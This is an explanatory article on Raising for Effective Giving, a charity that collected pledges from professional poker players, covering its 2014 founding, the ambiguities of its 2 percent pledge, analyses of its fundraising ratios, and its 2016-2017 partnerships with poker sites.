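# Raising for Effective Giving: How a Charity Raised Money Through Pledges by Poker Professionals

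## The 2014 launch: what players pledged and how they were recruited

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) is a fundraising charity that asks professional poker players to give part of their poker income, usually at least 2 percent, to charities it judges cost-effective. A small group of players and Swiss campaigners launched it in Las Vegas on 3 July 2014, during the World Series of Poker, poker's best-known annual tournament series. REG raises money for other groups' aid programmes and research but runs none itself.

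REG came out of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to help others most with the resources at hand, and then acting on the answer. REG's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), was still called GBS Switzerland in 2014. Caviola, a co-founder and former director of EAF, describes the foundation in *Effective altruism* as an incubator of projects, including REG.

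REG kept a short list of recommended charities, which emphasized global health at the launch. Goldstein (2014), in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, mentions deworming medicine and bed nets against malaria, and gives the cost of saving one life as a key criterion. The list also included animal charities such as The Humane League and research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Donors cannot use cost per life saved to rank those groups against bed nets. Boeree, in *To be a better philanthropist, think like a poker player*, allows for this by describing the charities as "either highly effective or projected to be very effective", and such projections involve a good deal of guesswork.

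Suppose a charity like REG spends $20,000 in a year and its members send $100,000 to the charities on its list. The $100,000 is its money moved, the donations it records as having reached other charities through its work. Dividing that by the $20,000 spent gives a fundraising ratio of 5 to 1. If the members would have given $40,000 anyway, only the remaining $60,000 counts as counterfactual donations, money that nobody would have given without the fundraiser, and the ratio drops to 3 to 1. Bank records can confirm the money moved, but no record can confirm how much of it was counterfactual, because that depends on what the members would have done without the fundraiser.

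### The founding

Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher, had been urging the public to give to the charities that reduce the most suffering, but had met resistance. Some newspaper articles argued that people should praise all altruistic efforts equally and not rank them. According to Goldstein, Mannino went looking for people who had money, understood rankings and were a little coldhearted.

Liv Boeree, a poker professional whose winnings included a $1.6 million prize, had meanwhile begun asking fellow players at tournaments what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, and she travelled to Switzerland, where they had dinner. "They completely sold me," she told NPR. In a later account, Boeree said the effective altruists had approached the players first, to talk about raising funds through the poker industry.

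Philipp Gruissem, another of the founders, had decided to become an effective altruist before REG launched. He told Fast (2014) so in *Q&A With Poker Super High Roller Extraordinaire Philipp Gruissem*, an interview at a tournament in the Bahamas in January 2014, six months before the launch, and said that four or five years of nonstop poker had left him bored. He was already giving 10 percent of his earnings, five times the minimum REG later set. He first gave to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm disease, and later also gave to an effective altruism group, which spent the money on events to win over more people. His donations would therefore be a poor example of giving that happened because of REG.

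Accounts differ on who founded REG. Boeree, Gruissem and Igor Kurganov, a friend of Gruissem's from the high-stakes circuit, appear on all the full lists. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*, citing REG's team page, adds Stefan Huber. Goldstein names only Boeree and Mannino, "along with a few other people", and some lists include EAF.

### What 2 percent meant

Members promised to give at least 2 percent to qualifying charities, which included REG's parent organisation. A player could therefore keep the promise by funding the organisation that had asked for it. Such a gift can pay for the fundraising and also be counted as money raised, unless the accounts separate the two.

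Nothing suggests that anyone could enforce the pledge. Goldstein writes that players "promised", and neither that report nor the founders' writing from July 2014 mentions a contract, an audit or a penalty. Such public promises have a mixed record, even among the very rich. According to EA Forum's *Effective giving*, only 36 percent of the original Giving Pledge signers who have since died had met their commitment to give away half their wealth. That commitment is far larger than REG's 2 percent, so the figure can't be used to estimate REG's default rate.

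Sources differ on what the pledged percentage applied to. Goldstein reports "at least two percent of their winnings", other descriptions say "income", and PokerGO News has "2% of their yearly profit". The difference matters more in tournament poker than in most professions, because players pay an entry fee for every event and lose it in most of them. Published prize totals leave those fees out. Fast credits Gruissem with $4,494,419 in live tournaments in 2013, but warns against taking such totals at face value because the players who top them have also spent the most on entries.

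A hypothetical player who collects $500,000 in prizes in a year after paying $350,000 in entry fees would owe $10,000 if the 2 percent pledge applied to prizes, or $3,000 if it applied to profit. The $10,000 would be 6.7 percent of the player's $150,000 profit. A player with $200,000 in prizes and $250,000 in fees would have lost $50,000, but would still owe $4,000 if the pledge applied to prizes, and nothing if it applied to profit.

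Backers complicate the calculation further, because professionals often sell shares of their "action". An investor pays part of the entry fee and receives the same share of any prize. If the invented player sells 60 percent at cost, the backers pay $210,000 of the fees and collect $300,000 of the prizes. The player pays the other $140,000 in fees and keeps $200,000 in prizes, a profit of $60,000.

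| 2 percent of | Player keeps all the action | Player sells 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes the player keeps | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit after entry fees | $3,000 | $1,200 |

The same reported result of $500,000 can therefore lead to a donation of $10,000 or $1,200, even if the player is honest in both cases. Some backers go further and pay every fee. *Backing poker players*, a thread on a traders' forum, quotes an example in which $50,000 remained after costs and the player and backer took $25,000 each. Outsiders rarely know who owns what share of a player, so people watching a final table could not work out what a member owed.

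Boeree's experience hints at how members understood the pledge. She told NPR in December 2014 that, after a rough few months, she had had no poker winnings to give away since the launch. A professional who enters tournaments for half a year will usually collect some prizes, so "no winnings" probably meant no profit. Basing the pledge on profit is also more sensible, because players owe nothing when they lose money. But the amount owed still depends on the accounting period. A player who loses $150,000 one year and makes $150,000 the next has earned nothing over the two years, yet would owe $3,000 under a pledge on yearly profit. Giving What We Can, whose members promise 10 percent, reduces this problem by counting over a lifetime. Members may skip a year and catch up later, according to *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge*.

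### Why poker players

REG's founders believed that poker trains people in the kind of reasoning effective altruism requires. Central to that reasoning is expected value (EV), the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A player who risks $100 for a 30 percent chance of winning $400 will usually lose, but the bet is worth 0.3 × $400 − 0.7 × $100, or $50 on average, and a good player makes it without regret. Someone comfortable with that calculation should also be comfortable funding a charity that may fail, or choosing one good cause over another based on the numbers. Boeree told NPR that the whole world runs on mathematics and that those who ignore it "make bad decisions".

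The founders applied the same reasoning to professional poker three weeks after the launch. Dan Colman had just won the One Drop, a tournament with a $1 million entry fee, and then wrote that poker harms the many people who lose more than they can afford. GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014), a reply that Kurganov co-wrote, concedes the harm but argues that a professional who donates still does more good than damage. It reasons that if one winner left the game, another would take the same money from the same losers and would be less likely to give it away. It weighs the remaining harm against the good that donations do, citing the figure that $500 a year protects 1,000 children against parasitic worms.

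The reply is a better defense of giving than of playing. The argument works only if the donations outweigh whatever harm the extra player causes, and the founders never say what share of winnings would be enough. By their own figure, the hypothetical player above would protect 6,000 children for a year if the pledge applies to profit, and 20,000 if it applies to winnings. The founders don't estimate how much harm one more professional does, so it is unclear whether either donation would outweigh it.

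Poker players' winnings were a more obvious attraction for a fundraiser. The 2014 Main Event, the championship of the World Series, guaranteed its winner $10 million. The top players were also a small, closely connected group. Gruissem, Kurganov and three other German professionals together won about $14 million in prizes in 2013, and Gruissem told Fast that their advantage came from sharing ideas, while players from other countries mostly worked alone. A fundraiser who convinced one member of such a group could be introduced to the others.

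There is decent evidence that poker players won large prizes and were well connected to one another, though the prize totals overstate what they could give. The evidence that they are unusually receptive to arguments about cost-effectiveness is much thinner. It consists mainly of the founders, who were already persuaded before REG existed. Dickens (2015), in *More on REG's Room for More Funding*, a sympathetic analysis by a prospective donor, supposes that there is "probably nothing special about poker players" and that people in similar fields would respond about as well. A commenter on the analysis disagreed, arguing that top poker players are minor celebrities who care about their image and meet constantly, whereas fantasy sports professionals work alone and out of public view. If the commenter is right, REG's early success owed more to reputation and friendship than to arguments about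 expected value. Nobody had made the same pitch to a comparable group in another profession, so the launch could not show whether poker players were unusually receptive.

### Recruiting at the tables

REG recruited players mainly through friendship. A staff member told Dickens in late 2015 that the charity had had most success through personal contact, and estimated that about 70 percent of high-earning players had heard of REG, many of them only in passing. The 70 percent figure is an insider's guess, but it is consistent with a campaign whose founders worked alongside the people they hoped to recruit.

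REG also recruited through publicity. Members wore a patch with the letters REG on their sleeves at tournaments, where opponents and, at televised tables, the audience could see it. The Main Event's format also helped because play stopped in July with nine players left and resumed in November, giving the finalists four months of press attention. Two of the nine in 2014, Martin Jacobson and Jorryt van Hoof, were REG members. Jacobson won, wearing the patch on his left sleeve, and later gave part of the prize through REG.

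The poker press had taken an interest well before that. Gruissem and Kurganov appeared on the PokerNews podcast, and the magazine *Bluff Europe* ran an article in September. The NPR report followed on 24 December and reached listeners who didn't follow poker. Such coverage could attract donors from outside the game, but it also made it harder for members to quietly drop their pledges.

Little of this was new. Two professionals, Rafe Furst and Phil Gordon, had started Bad Beat on Cancer in 2003 for the Prevent Cancer Foundation, an American charity whose board they sat on. Players gave at least 1 percent of their tournament winnings, and the Prevent Cancer Foundation (2010) reported that the campaign had raised more than $3.2 million by May 2010. Some of that money came from charity tournaments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Gains Bigger Share of Pot Among Poker Pros* (2009) attributes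 an earlier total of $2 million to pledges and tournaments together.

Its recruiters worked much as REG's later did. According to the Prevent Cancer Foundation, Gordon, Furst and some friends wore women's tracksuits to collect pledges at the 2010 World Series and gave an interview to the sports channel ESPN. Phil Ivey, Phil Hellmuth and hundreds of others signed up over the years, and the campaign became the Series' official charity in 2011. Its results also show how much a pledge scheme depends on a few lucky members. According to the foundation's figures, two players who had pledged reached the 2010 Main Event final and won more than $5 million and more than $800,000. One percent of their combined winnings is about $58,000, while the campaign raised a little over $125,000 from hundreds of players at the entire 2011 Series.

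REG doubled the minimum rate and replaced the single cause with a list chosen for cost-effectiveness. Some poker players already gave to charity before REG. Barry Greenstein had donated all of the nearly $5.5 million he won in tournaments, according to Card Player's *Many Poker Pros Donate a Portion of Winnings*. Some of the money that REG moved may therefore have come from players who would otherwise have given to other charities. An effective altruist can still count that as a gain if the new charity does far more with each dollar than the old one, but the gain comes from redirecting money rather than raising more of it.

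### Elder's objection: give now or leave it in a will?

In August 2014 Rupert Elder, a poker professional, questioned the timing of the pledge. He argued that players may do better to leave money to charity in their wills than to give it away during their careers. Louie Helm wrote a reply, and Mannino and Lukas Gloor wrote another together.

The dispute is part of an older one about whether to give now or later, which is more acute for poker professionals because their savings are also their working capital. A player needs a bankroll, a reserve large enough to survive long losing runs, and its size limits the stakes the player can afford. If a rising professional could increase a bankroll by 20 percent a year, $3,000 kept in it instead of donated today would become about $18,600 in ten years. Tax can also favor waiting. Giving What We Can's *Smart Legacy Giving* (2015) explains that British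 estates usually pay inheritance tax at 40 percent, and that some people there can quadruple a charitable bequest at no cost to themselves. Britain does not tax poker winnings, so a player there with no other income has no income tax to reclaim on a gift made during their lifetime.

On the other side, good done early can also compound. Giving What We Can's *Why give now* (2013) recommends that donors concerned with global poverty give at once, partly because healthier children learn more and later make their countries richer. And a player may go broke, or rewrite the will. Those considerations fit into one condition. Let *r* be the yearly return on money kept, *g* the yearly rate at which the benefit of an early gift grows, *t* the number of years until death and *q* the chance that the bequest really reaches the charity. Waiting does more good only if

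*q* × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))^*t* > 1.

If *q* is 36 percent, the figure for Giving Pledge signatories who have died, money kept for 40 years would have to grow about 2.6 percent a year faster than the benefit of giving early. A signed will is probably more reliable than a pledge alone, which lowers the growth required. A high-stakes poker career raises it again, because a losing streak can wipe out the bankroll that earns the return.

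Elder's case is strongest for a young player who is short of capital and improving fast. It weakens as the bankroll grows, because a player who can already afford the largest games gains little from another dollar in reserve, and one who cannot may sell action to backers. The pledge's small size also weakens the case. For the invented player with $150,000 in profit, a $3,000 donation is less than 1 percent of the year's entry fees. Only the stricter reading of the pledge, 2 percent of all prizes, would strain a bankroll, because the player would owe money even in losing years.

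If players had waited to give through their wills, REG would also have lost its method of recruitment, because people can see a patch on a player's sleeve but not a promise in a will. Giving also helped Gruissem at the table. He told Fast that when poker stopped being fun, thinking about the donations got him back on track.

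## The first reports, 2014 to 2015: donations, costs and the 10 to 1 claim

REG had 87 members by mid-November 2014, four months after the launch. It published a breakdown of their donations by charity, at first every quarter and later every half year. The reports counted only donations that players had already made.

A fundraising charity that counts promises has to guess how many donors will keep them. *2015 donations*, a December 2015 post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, explains why a donor who generally distrusts fundraising charities sent REG $5,000. One reason was that REG did not count promised donations. As an example of weak evidence, the post cites Giving What We Can, which counted gifts due in 40 years' time from people who had never donated. Giving What We Can could say only that between 45 and 80 percent of members who joined before 2014 had fulfilled their pledge. Poker players'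 donations would probably have been even harder to predict, because their incomes vary widely from year to year.

In *My Cause Selection*, Dickens (2015) compiled REG's first four quarterly reports into a table while deciding where to give his own money. The donation figures for this period come from that table and are in thousands of dollars.

| Quarter | EAF (then GBS Switzerland) | Animal Charity Evaluators | Vegetarian advocacy | Speculative | MIRI | Other | Total |
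|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2014 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 38 |
| Q4 2014 | 126 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 93 | 369 |
| Q1 2015 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 57 |
| Q2 2015 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 53 | 50 | 153 |
| All four | 178 | 25 | 100 | 45 | 53 | 216 | 617 |

The "vegetarian advocacy" money went to groups with high ratings from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which researches and recommends animal charities. Dickens uses "speculative" for unconventional organizations that work for animals, such as the Nonhuman Rights Project. Most of the "other" money went to GiveWell's top choices, especially bed nets. GiveWell is a charity evaluator best known for its work on global poverty.

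REG's parent, EAF, received $178,000, or 29 percent of the total, more than three times as much as MIRI. Dickens assumed that REG had spent roughly $100,000 over the four quarters, so players' gifts to EAF could in principle have covered all of REG's fundraising costs.

### Jacobson's $250,000

Sixty percent of the money arrived in the last quarter of 2014, and most of that probably came from one player, Martin Jacobson. He won $10 million at the Main Event in November and gave $250,000 of it through REG, somewhat more than 2 percent of the prize, or $200,000. News of the gift appeared in February 2015, but REG almost certainly recorded it in the quarter of the win, because no other quarter's total reaches $250,000. The total for the first three months of 2015 was only $57,000.

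A smaller sum suggests the same thing. REG offered to match up to $25,000 in donations to Animal Ethics, a group that campaigns against the mistreatment of animals. Animal Ethics told its supporters that Jacobson's donation had made the offer possible and that they had until 12 April to give. Dickens counted Animal Ethics among the speculative groups, and the total for those groups in the last quarter of 2014 is exactly $25,000. If that is the same money, REG counted it when Jacobson gave it, before the match had finished.

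Jacobson's $250,000 gift depended on a good deal of luck. Card Player's *Martin Jacobson Wins 2014 World Series of Poker Main Event* reports that he had less than ten big blinds with six players left. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets in each hand, and a player with so few must usually risk all their chips soon. Without the gift, REG's total for 2014 would have been $157,000 plus whatever Jacobson gave from a smaller prize, instead of $407,000. If the other 86 members gave all of that $157,000, they averaged about $1,800 each.

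### Testing the 10 to 1 ratio

Dickens puts REG's fundraising ratio for 2014 at 10 to 1 and its expenses for the year at $52,318. Together, these figures imply donations of about $523,000, but the two quarters of 2014 in his table add up to $407,000.

| Donations counted for 2014 | Amount | Ratio to expenses |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded donations | $407,000 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Without gifts to EAF | $263,000 | 5.0 to 1 |
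| Without Jacobson's gift | $157,000 | 3.0 to 1 |

Dickens does not show how the 10 to 1 ratio was calculated. REG may have used a lower cost, since donations of $407,000 would give that ratio at a cost of $40,700, or it may have included donations that the quarterly reports assigned to another period. Adding donations from the first quarter of 2015, but not that quarter's costs, raises the ratio only to 8.9 to 1. Without the original calculation, 7.8 to 1 is the highest ratio that the published figures support.

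The lower figure of 5 to 1 is a better measure of what REG did for other charities. EAF appears to have come to agree, since it later excluded gifts to itself and to REG from the totals for these years. Even 5 to 1 is higher than the ratio for The Life You Can Save, another fundraising charity. Its *2014 in review* puts the money it moved that year at over $700,000, almost three times what it spent.

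It is harder to decide whether to leave out Jacobson's gift. Taking out both his gift and the gifts to EAF leaves between $20,000 and $139,000, depending on how much of his money went to EAF, and a ratio between 0.4 and 2.7 to 1. That is too harsh, because a charity recruits tournament players partly for the small chance of a very large donation. But counting the whole $250,000 treats a rare win as typical. A fair estimate would multiply such a gift by its probability, which can't be worked out from six months of results.

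The first half of 2015 provides a rough check, because the Jacobson money was probably already counted in the previous year's total. Players gave $210,000, including $176,000 to charities other than EAF, REG's parent organization. If REG's costs for those six months were about $48,000, as Dickens's assumption implies, the ratio of donations to costs was 4.4 to 1, or 3.7 to 1 excluding donations to EAF. REG could evidently raise several times its costs without a world champion's donation, though the cost figure is an extrapolation and the $53,000 for MIRI may have come from only one or two people.

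### Dickens's weighted ratio

All of these ratios count a dollar for bed nets and a dollar for AI research equally. Dickens thought some of REG's charities did far more good than others, so he calculated a weighted fundraising ratio. He gave his favorite charity a weight of 1 and each of the others a fraction of that, according to how much good he thought it did. He then multiplied each charity's donations by its weight and divided the sum by REG's costs.

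He did this twice because he was unsure which cause mattered most. For one set of weights, he assumed that AI safety matters most and that MIRI is the best charity. For the other, he assumed that animal welfare matters most and that ACE is the best charity. Donations are again in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Raised | AI weight | AI value | Animal weight | Animal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
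| EAF | 178 | 0.2 | 35.6 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| ACE | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 |
| Speculative | 45 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| MIRI | 53 | 1 | 53.0 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| Other | 216 | 0.1 | 21.6 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Total | 617 | | 156.2 | | 145.3 |

With costs of $100,000, the weighted ratio is about 1.6 to 1 if AI safety matters most and 1.5 to 1 if animal welfare does. A dollar given to REG would do as much good as $1.60 given directly to MIRI, or $1.50 given directly to ACE. Dickens describes this as a drop from 10 to 1, but the unweighted ratio for the same donations and costs is 6.2 to 1, so the weights account for less of the drop than he suggests.

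Dickens considered 1.5 to 1 high enough to outweigh his doubts about REG, though "not by a wide margin". His uncertainty about which of the two causes mattered more decided the question in REG's favor. By his weights, $100 given to MIRI is worth $100 if AI safety matters most, but only $20 if animal welfare does. The same amount is worth $50 or $100 if given to ACE, and about $156 or $145 if given to REG, so REG is the best choice in either case. He also thought REG's leaders were competent and expected the movement to learn something from an unusual fundraising method. Ruairi Donnelly, REG's executive director, had told him that the group was meeting more donors interested in the far future. Dickens considered splitting his money equally between REG and MIRI, then gave all of it to REG.

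The hedge works only because Dickens kept his weights close together. He thought one could argue that MIRI was 1,000 times more effective than anything else on the list, but he distrusted such arguments and rated it only ten times better than bed nets. A donor who believed the larger figure would care almost entirely about the $53,000 that REG raised for MIRI. That is about half of what REG is supposed to have cost, so such a donor would do better to give to MIRI directly. Likewise, a donor convinced that ACE is vastly better than the rest would do better to skip REG, which raised $25,000 for it. REG therefore looks best to someone who thinks that charities differ a good deal in effectiveness, but not enormously.

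The weight for EAF matters nearly as much. Dickens assumed that none of the $178,000 for REG's parent EAF went back to REG, where it might have raised more money, and called this conservative. But he also valued each of those dollars at twice a dollar for bed nets, though he had little evidence of what EAF's other projects achieved. If the weight were zero, the two ratios would fall to 1.2 and 1.1. Without the $53,000 for MIRI, the AI ratio would be almost exactly 1 to 1, even with EAF's gifts included.

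Dickens addressed the worry that these donations were flukes. He argued that REG was likely to keep raising money for MIRI and the animal charities because it had done so from several people and over multiple quarters. The table only partly supports this, since all the money for MIRI came in one quarter, and so did all the money for ACE and vegetarian advocacy.

Dickens also guessed REG's costs. He had a figure for 2014, when REG operated for about half a year, and roughly doubled it. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman raised a more general problem with how fundraising charities count costs. His example was Charity Science, which claimed to raise $9 for every dollar spent. He noted that its staff worked for very little, and that the ratio would have been far lower if it had counted what they could have earned elsewhere. Dickens thought this was a smaller problem for the other fundraising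 charities he looked at, including REG. Still, $56,000 of uncounted staff time over the four quarters would have brought REG's AI ratio down to 1 to 1.

Dickens wrote that he would probably not donate if REG's ordinary fundraising ratio fell to 5 to 1 and REG raised no more for far-future charities, but he thought such a large fall was unlikely in the near future. By his own table and assumed costs, the ratio was already 6.2 to 1, or 4.4 to 1 without the gifts to EAF, so his decision was much closer than the 10 to 1 figure suggested.

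### Would the players have given anyway?

None of these ratios subtracts the donations that players would have made without REG. Dickens thought this was a serious problem for Giving What We Can, because he and many of his friends had signed its pledge and would have given just as much without it. He was more confident about REG because it mostly approached players who had not been involved in effective altruism. He argued that even players who already planned to donate large sums would almost certainly have chosen much less effective charities. The Aceso Under Glass post describes poker players as a group that was "donating minimally before".

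That description is too strong. Hundreds of players had joined Bad Beat on Cancer in the decade before REG, and Barry Greenstein had given away millions. Dickens's version is easier to defend because it allows for such donors, and it can be tested with his weights. If players would have given the entire $617,000 anyway, to charities only a tenth as good as bed nets, the good that REG displaced would be worth about $6,000 on the AI weights, and REG's ratio would fall only from 1.6 to 1.5. If they would have given all of it to bed nets, the displaced good would be worth about $62,000, and the ratio would fall to 0.9, below break-even.

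How much credit REG deserves depends on which players gave the money. A gift from someone who had never heard of effective altruism and would otherwise have supported a local hospital counts strongly in REG's favor. Gifts from Philipp Gruissem, who was an effective altruist before REG existed, would add little. The reports break down donations by recipient, not by donor, so they don't show how much of the $617,000 came from people like Gruissem. Gifts to EAF seem the most likely to have come from such donors, because EAF was probably the recipient least familiar to players new to the movement.

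Giving What We Can estimated this share for its own members. Of the $2,438,289 given by those who had joined before 2014, it judged $1,243,527, or 51 percent, to be counterfactual. If REG's share were also 51 percent and the rest would have gone to the same charities anyway, its 5 to 1 ratio for 2014 would be about 2.6 to 1, and both of Dickens's weighted ratios would fall below 1. REG's share was probably higher, for the reasons Dickens gives, but his result holds only if it was at least 64 percent under the AI weights and 69 percent under the animal weights.

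Even when donations clearly resulted from REG's work, it is hard to say who deserves the credit. One commenter pointed out that the founders of fundraising charities tend to be enthusiastic networkers who would raise some of the money without an organization. This fits REG, since Boeree was urging other players to think about their contribution to the world before she met Mannino. In the same discussion, a representative of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours claimed that REG probably wouldn't exist without 80,000 Hours. Another commenter rejected that as too generous to 80,000 Hours. If both charities counted the same players' donations in full, a donor comparing their ratios would count those donations twice.

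### Could REG use more money?

A new donor needed to know what REG would do with additional money, but even a carefully adjusted ratio is only an average over money already spent. Dickens thought REG was spending about $100,000 a year and expected it to make good use of another $100,000 a year. A commenter on his essay was unconvinced, because a small budget alone is not evidence that a charity can use a larger one.

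In its reply, REG listed several uses for more money. It had reserves for about six months and wanted twelve, so that it could try new things without constantly worrying about its own funding. It had turned down a marketing specialist with ten years' experience in the poker industry, although its staff thought she would clearly be worth the cost. It also wanted someone to organize charity tournaments, build partnerships with poker companies and keep in touch with members, and it planned to approach other groups such as fantasy sports players.

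Six more months of reserves would have taken about $50,000, half of what Dickens thought REG could absorb, and would not have recruited any players directly. Hiring the marketing specialist was a stronger reason to donate, because Dickens thought she would probably be much better at the job than anyone at REG. If so, new donations might achieve more than earlier ones had. But a commenter had heard second-hand that two people involved, Lukas Gloor and Tobias Pulver, had considered one and a half full-time positions sufficient for REG the year before. Even if that hearsay was accurate, a growing charity can reasonably change its mind within a year.

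REG might also run short of new members to recruit, since it estimated that about 70 percent of high-earning players already knew of it. In a follow-up essay in November 2015, Dickens reported that Pulver was still optimistic about growth, and noted that REG's staff had never spoken to many of those players. Dickens expected REG to find more members among them, but would not have been surprised if returns fell rapidly once it reached about twice its size at the time. He also discounted Pulver's optimism a little, since people who work at a charity have an incentive to believe that it can absorb more money.

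If the 70 percent figure is roughly right, further publicity would have been a poor use of donations. Personal contact worked better, but it takes staff time and travel for each new member, which a well-connected recruiter could have helped with. REG had made little effort to reach lower-earning players, who are far more numerous but give less. Under a 2 percent pledge, a player who collects $50,000 in prizes a year owes at most $1,000, so REG would have needed at least 250 such players to match Jacobson's gift.

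Because the $100,000 gap was small, donors also had to avoid giving more between them than was needed to fill it. One participant in the November discussion had about $38,000 left to give that year. Another advised against sending it all to REG and guessed that $20,000 would not displace gifts from others. Someone else suggested waiting until REG had finished its fundraising and then covering any shortfall. Donors also asked REG for an itemized budget and past accounts, which would have been more useful to them than these guesses.

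Dickens later withdrew his estimate in an update to the November essay. He explained that he had written the essay before the winter fundraising season and no longer knew enough about REG's finances to say whether it had room for more funding. He added that he would not give again without learning more about how REG could use the money.

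## Expansion in 2016 and 2017: poker sites, casinos and attempts in other professions

In late 2015 REG saw two ways to grow without finding many more rich poker players. It could ask people in other professions to make the same pledge, or it could ask poker companies for money. Over the next two years it tried both. Poker companies gave more than $300,000, but the attempts in other professions achieved so little that EAF abandoned them in 2017.

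### The case for other professions

REG turned first to daily fantasy sports, in which contestants pay an entry fee, pick a team of real athletes and win money if those athletes play well. It was already working with DraftKings, which runs such contests. According to the EA Newsletter (2015), a bulletin for effective altruists, REG wanted money to hire several more full-time staff so that it could expand into fantasy sports, professional video gaming and finance. Dickens also mentioned tennis as a possibility.

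In his November 2015 essay, Dickens expected fantasy sports players to join at about the same rate as poker players because the two groups are so similar. He was less sure about more distant fields, though he would have been surprised if tennis players responded much worse. He also compared market sizes, citing estimates of $2.5 billion for daily fantasy sports in 2015 and $2.2 billion for online poker about two years earlier. But he recognized that top players' incomes mattered more to REG. His best evidence on incomes was an article reporting at least five fantasy professionals with tournament wins of over $1 million that year. If all five had pledged 2 percent of $1 million, REG would have raised $100,000, about as much as Dickens thought it spent in a year.

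One commenter, Alasdair, believed that top fantasy players were private. If so, REG's usual methods would be much less useful, since a fantasy player has no televised table at which to wear a patch and few friends in the business to introduce. Dickens accepted that this could make fundraising substantially harder. Another participant asked roughly how much money REG could expect from each new field, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

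Daily fantasy sports also carried a legal risk, because New York had just declared them illegal gambling. Dickens used made-up numbers to estimate the effect. If the market shrank by 20 percent and REG came to rely on it for 20 percent of its money moved, REG would lose 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of its money moved. That is a reasonable way to estimate the damage to REG as a whole, but the fantasy sports project would lose the full 20 percent.

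Alasdair thought Dickens had underestimated the danger, because poker is played worldwide while fantasy sports depended heavily on the United States, where other states might follow New York. One operator had already pulled out of 46 states. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Daily Fantasy Sports* explains that the contests were probably legal where they counted as games of skill and probably illegal where they counted as games of chance. In 2015, more than a dozen states considered whether to allow them.

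REG's executive director, Ruairi Donnelly, agreed in the discussion that the legal problems were significant, but said REG had not yet spent a huge amount of time on fantasy sports. Donnelly was more excited about trading and finance, where REG had just started work and where far more people had a lot of money. Progress was slow, and in March 2016 REG was still looking for a Director of Growth to help run its poker work and expand into finance, according to the EA Newsletter (2016). The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Our plans for 2017* promised further experiments, especially in trading, and a first attempt at corporate social responsibility (companies' giving and other good works).

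### Money from poker companies

Pledges tied REG's income to the luck of a few players, whereas a poker company could donate at every big tournament it ran, whoever won. REG also had to persuade only one company instead of dozens of players, though it could lose all of the company's donations if the company changed its mind.

The earliest recorded partnership of this kind was with King's Casino, which was to bring in donations from poker tournaments. Dickens thought this had some potential but gave no figure for the money raised. EAF doesn't mention the casino in its plans for 2017 or its review of that year, which suggests the partnership never raised much.

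The online sites gave far more. REG began working with PokerStars, the largest of them, in spring 2017, as the EA Newsletter (2017) reported. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*, PokerStars gave about $230,000, tied to its two largest online tournament series, to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. Its competitor 888poker gave $90,000 at its own largest events to organizations recommended by GiveWell. EAF does not explain how either company decided how much to give.

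It is only partly clear who decided where the money went. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that both sites "support REG's recommendations with regular donations". REG therefore seems to have proposed charities that the companies then accepted, with GiveWell's researchers supplying the list for 888poker. EAF does not say whether PokerStars chose MIRI and FHI from a longer list or REG suggested only those two. REG had reason to suggest them, because EAF's fundraising gave special priority to projects that could improve the long-term future.

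The choice of charity mattered more than the difference in size between the gifts. Under Dickens's weights for prioritizing AI safety, with FHI rated as highly as MIRI, the PokerStars gift counts as $230,000 and the 888poker gift as only $9,000. Under his animal welfare weights, the figures are $46,000 and $9,000. PokerStars also gave more than four times the $53,000 that REG had raised for MIRI in its first year. If PokerStars had never met REG, it might have supported a better-known charity or spent the money on advertising. REG could therefore deserve considerable credit even if PokerStars would have given the same amount elsewhere.

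EAF had also hoped to hold at least one poker tournament in 2017, as the first of a regular series. EAF's review lists no such tournament for that year, but in it EAF announced a charity tournament with PokerStars in the Bahamas for January 2018.

### Players' donations and the 2017 target

The largest player donation that EAF singled out in 2017, before the year-end matching campaign, came from two of REG's founders. Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov won a team event at the World Series of Poker and gave half of the $273,964 prize, about $137,000. The share they gave was 25 times the minimum pledge, but because they were founders, their gift isn't evidence of REG's ability to recruit new donors.

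Ben Pollak's donation is better evidence. He wore the REG patch at the final table of the Main Event, finished third for $3.5 million and promised $105,000, according to the EA Newsletter (2017). By the end of the year, EAF listed the money as donated. Pollak probably based the amount on his prize rather than his profit, since it is exactly 3 percent of the prize. Jack Sinclair also wore the patch and finished eighth, but EAF mentions no donation from him.

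REG also signed up ten well-known players as official ambassadors, a formal role for the kind of recruiting its founders had done since 2014. EAF does not credit the ambassadors with any particular donations.

EAF set REG a target of over half a million euros for 2017, roughly $525,000 to $600,000 at that year's exchange rates. REG raised just over $1 million before the matching campaign ended. About $560,000 of that came from PokerStars, 888poker, Pollak and the two founders, assuming EAF included the companies' donations in the total.

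The target was low because REG had already raised $597,820 in 2015 (EA Newsletter, 2016) and more than $1.4 million in 2016 (EA Newsletter, 2017). EAF had also wanted REG to keep its high fundraising ratio, and without the campaign it would have missed that goal by a wide margin. The figures for the whole of 2017 come from the EA Newsletter (2018).

| Period | Donations | Expenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
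| 2016 | more than $1.4 million | $80,000 | about 17 to 1 |
| 2017, before the matching campaign ended | just over $1 million | a little over $200,000 | about 5 to 1 |
| 2017, counterfactual donations for the whole year | $4.3 million | a little over $200,000 | about 20 to 1 |

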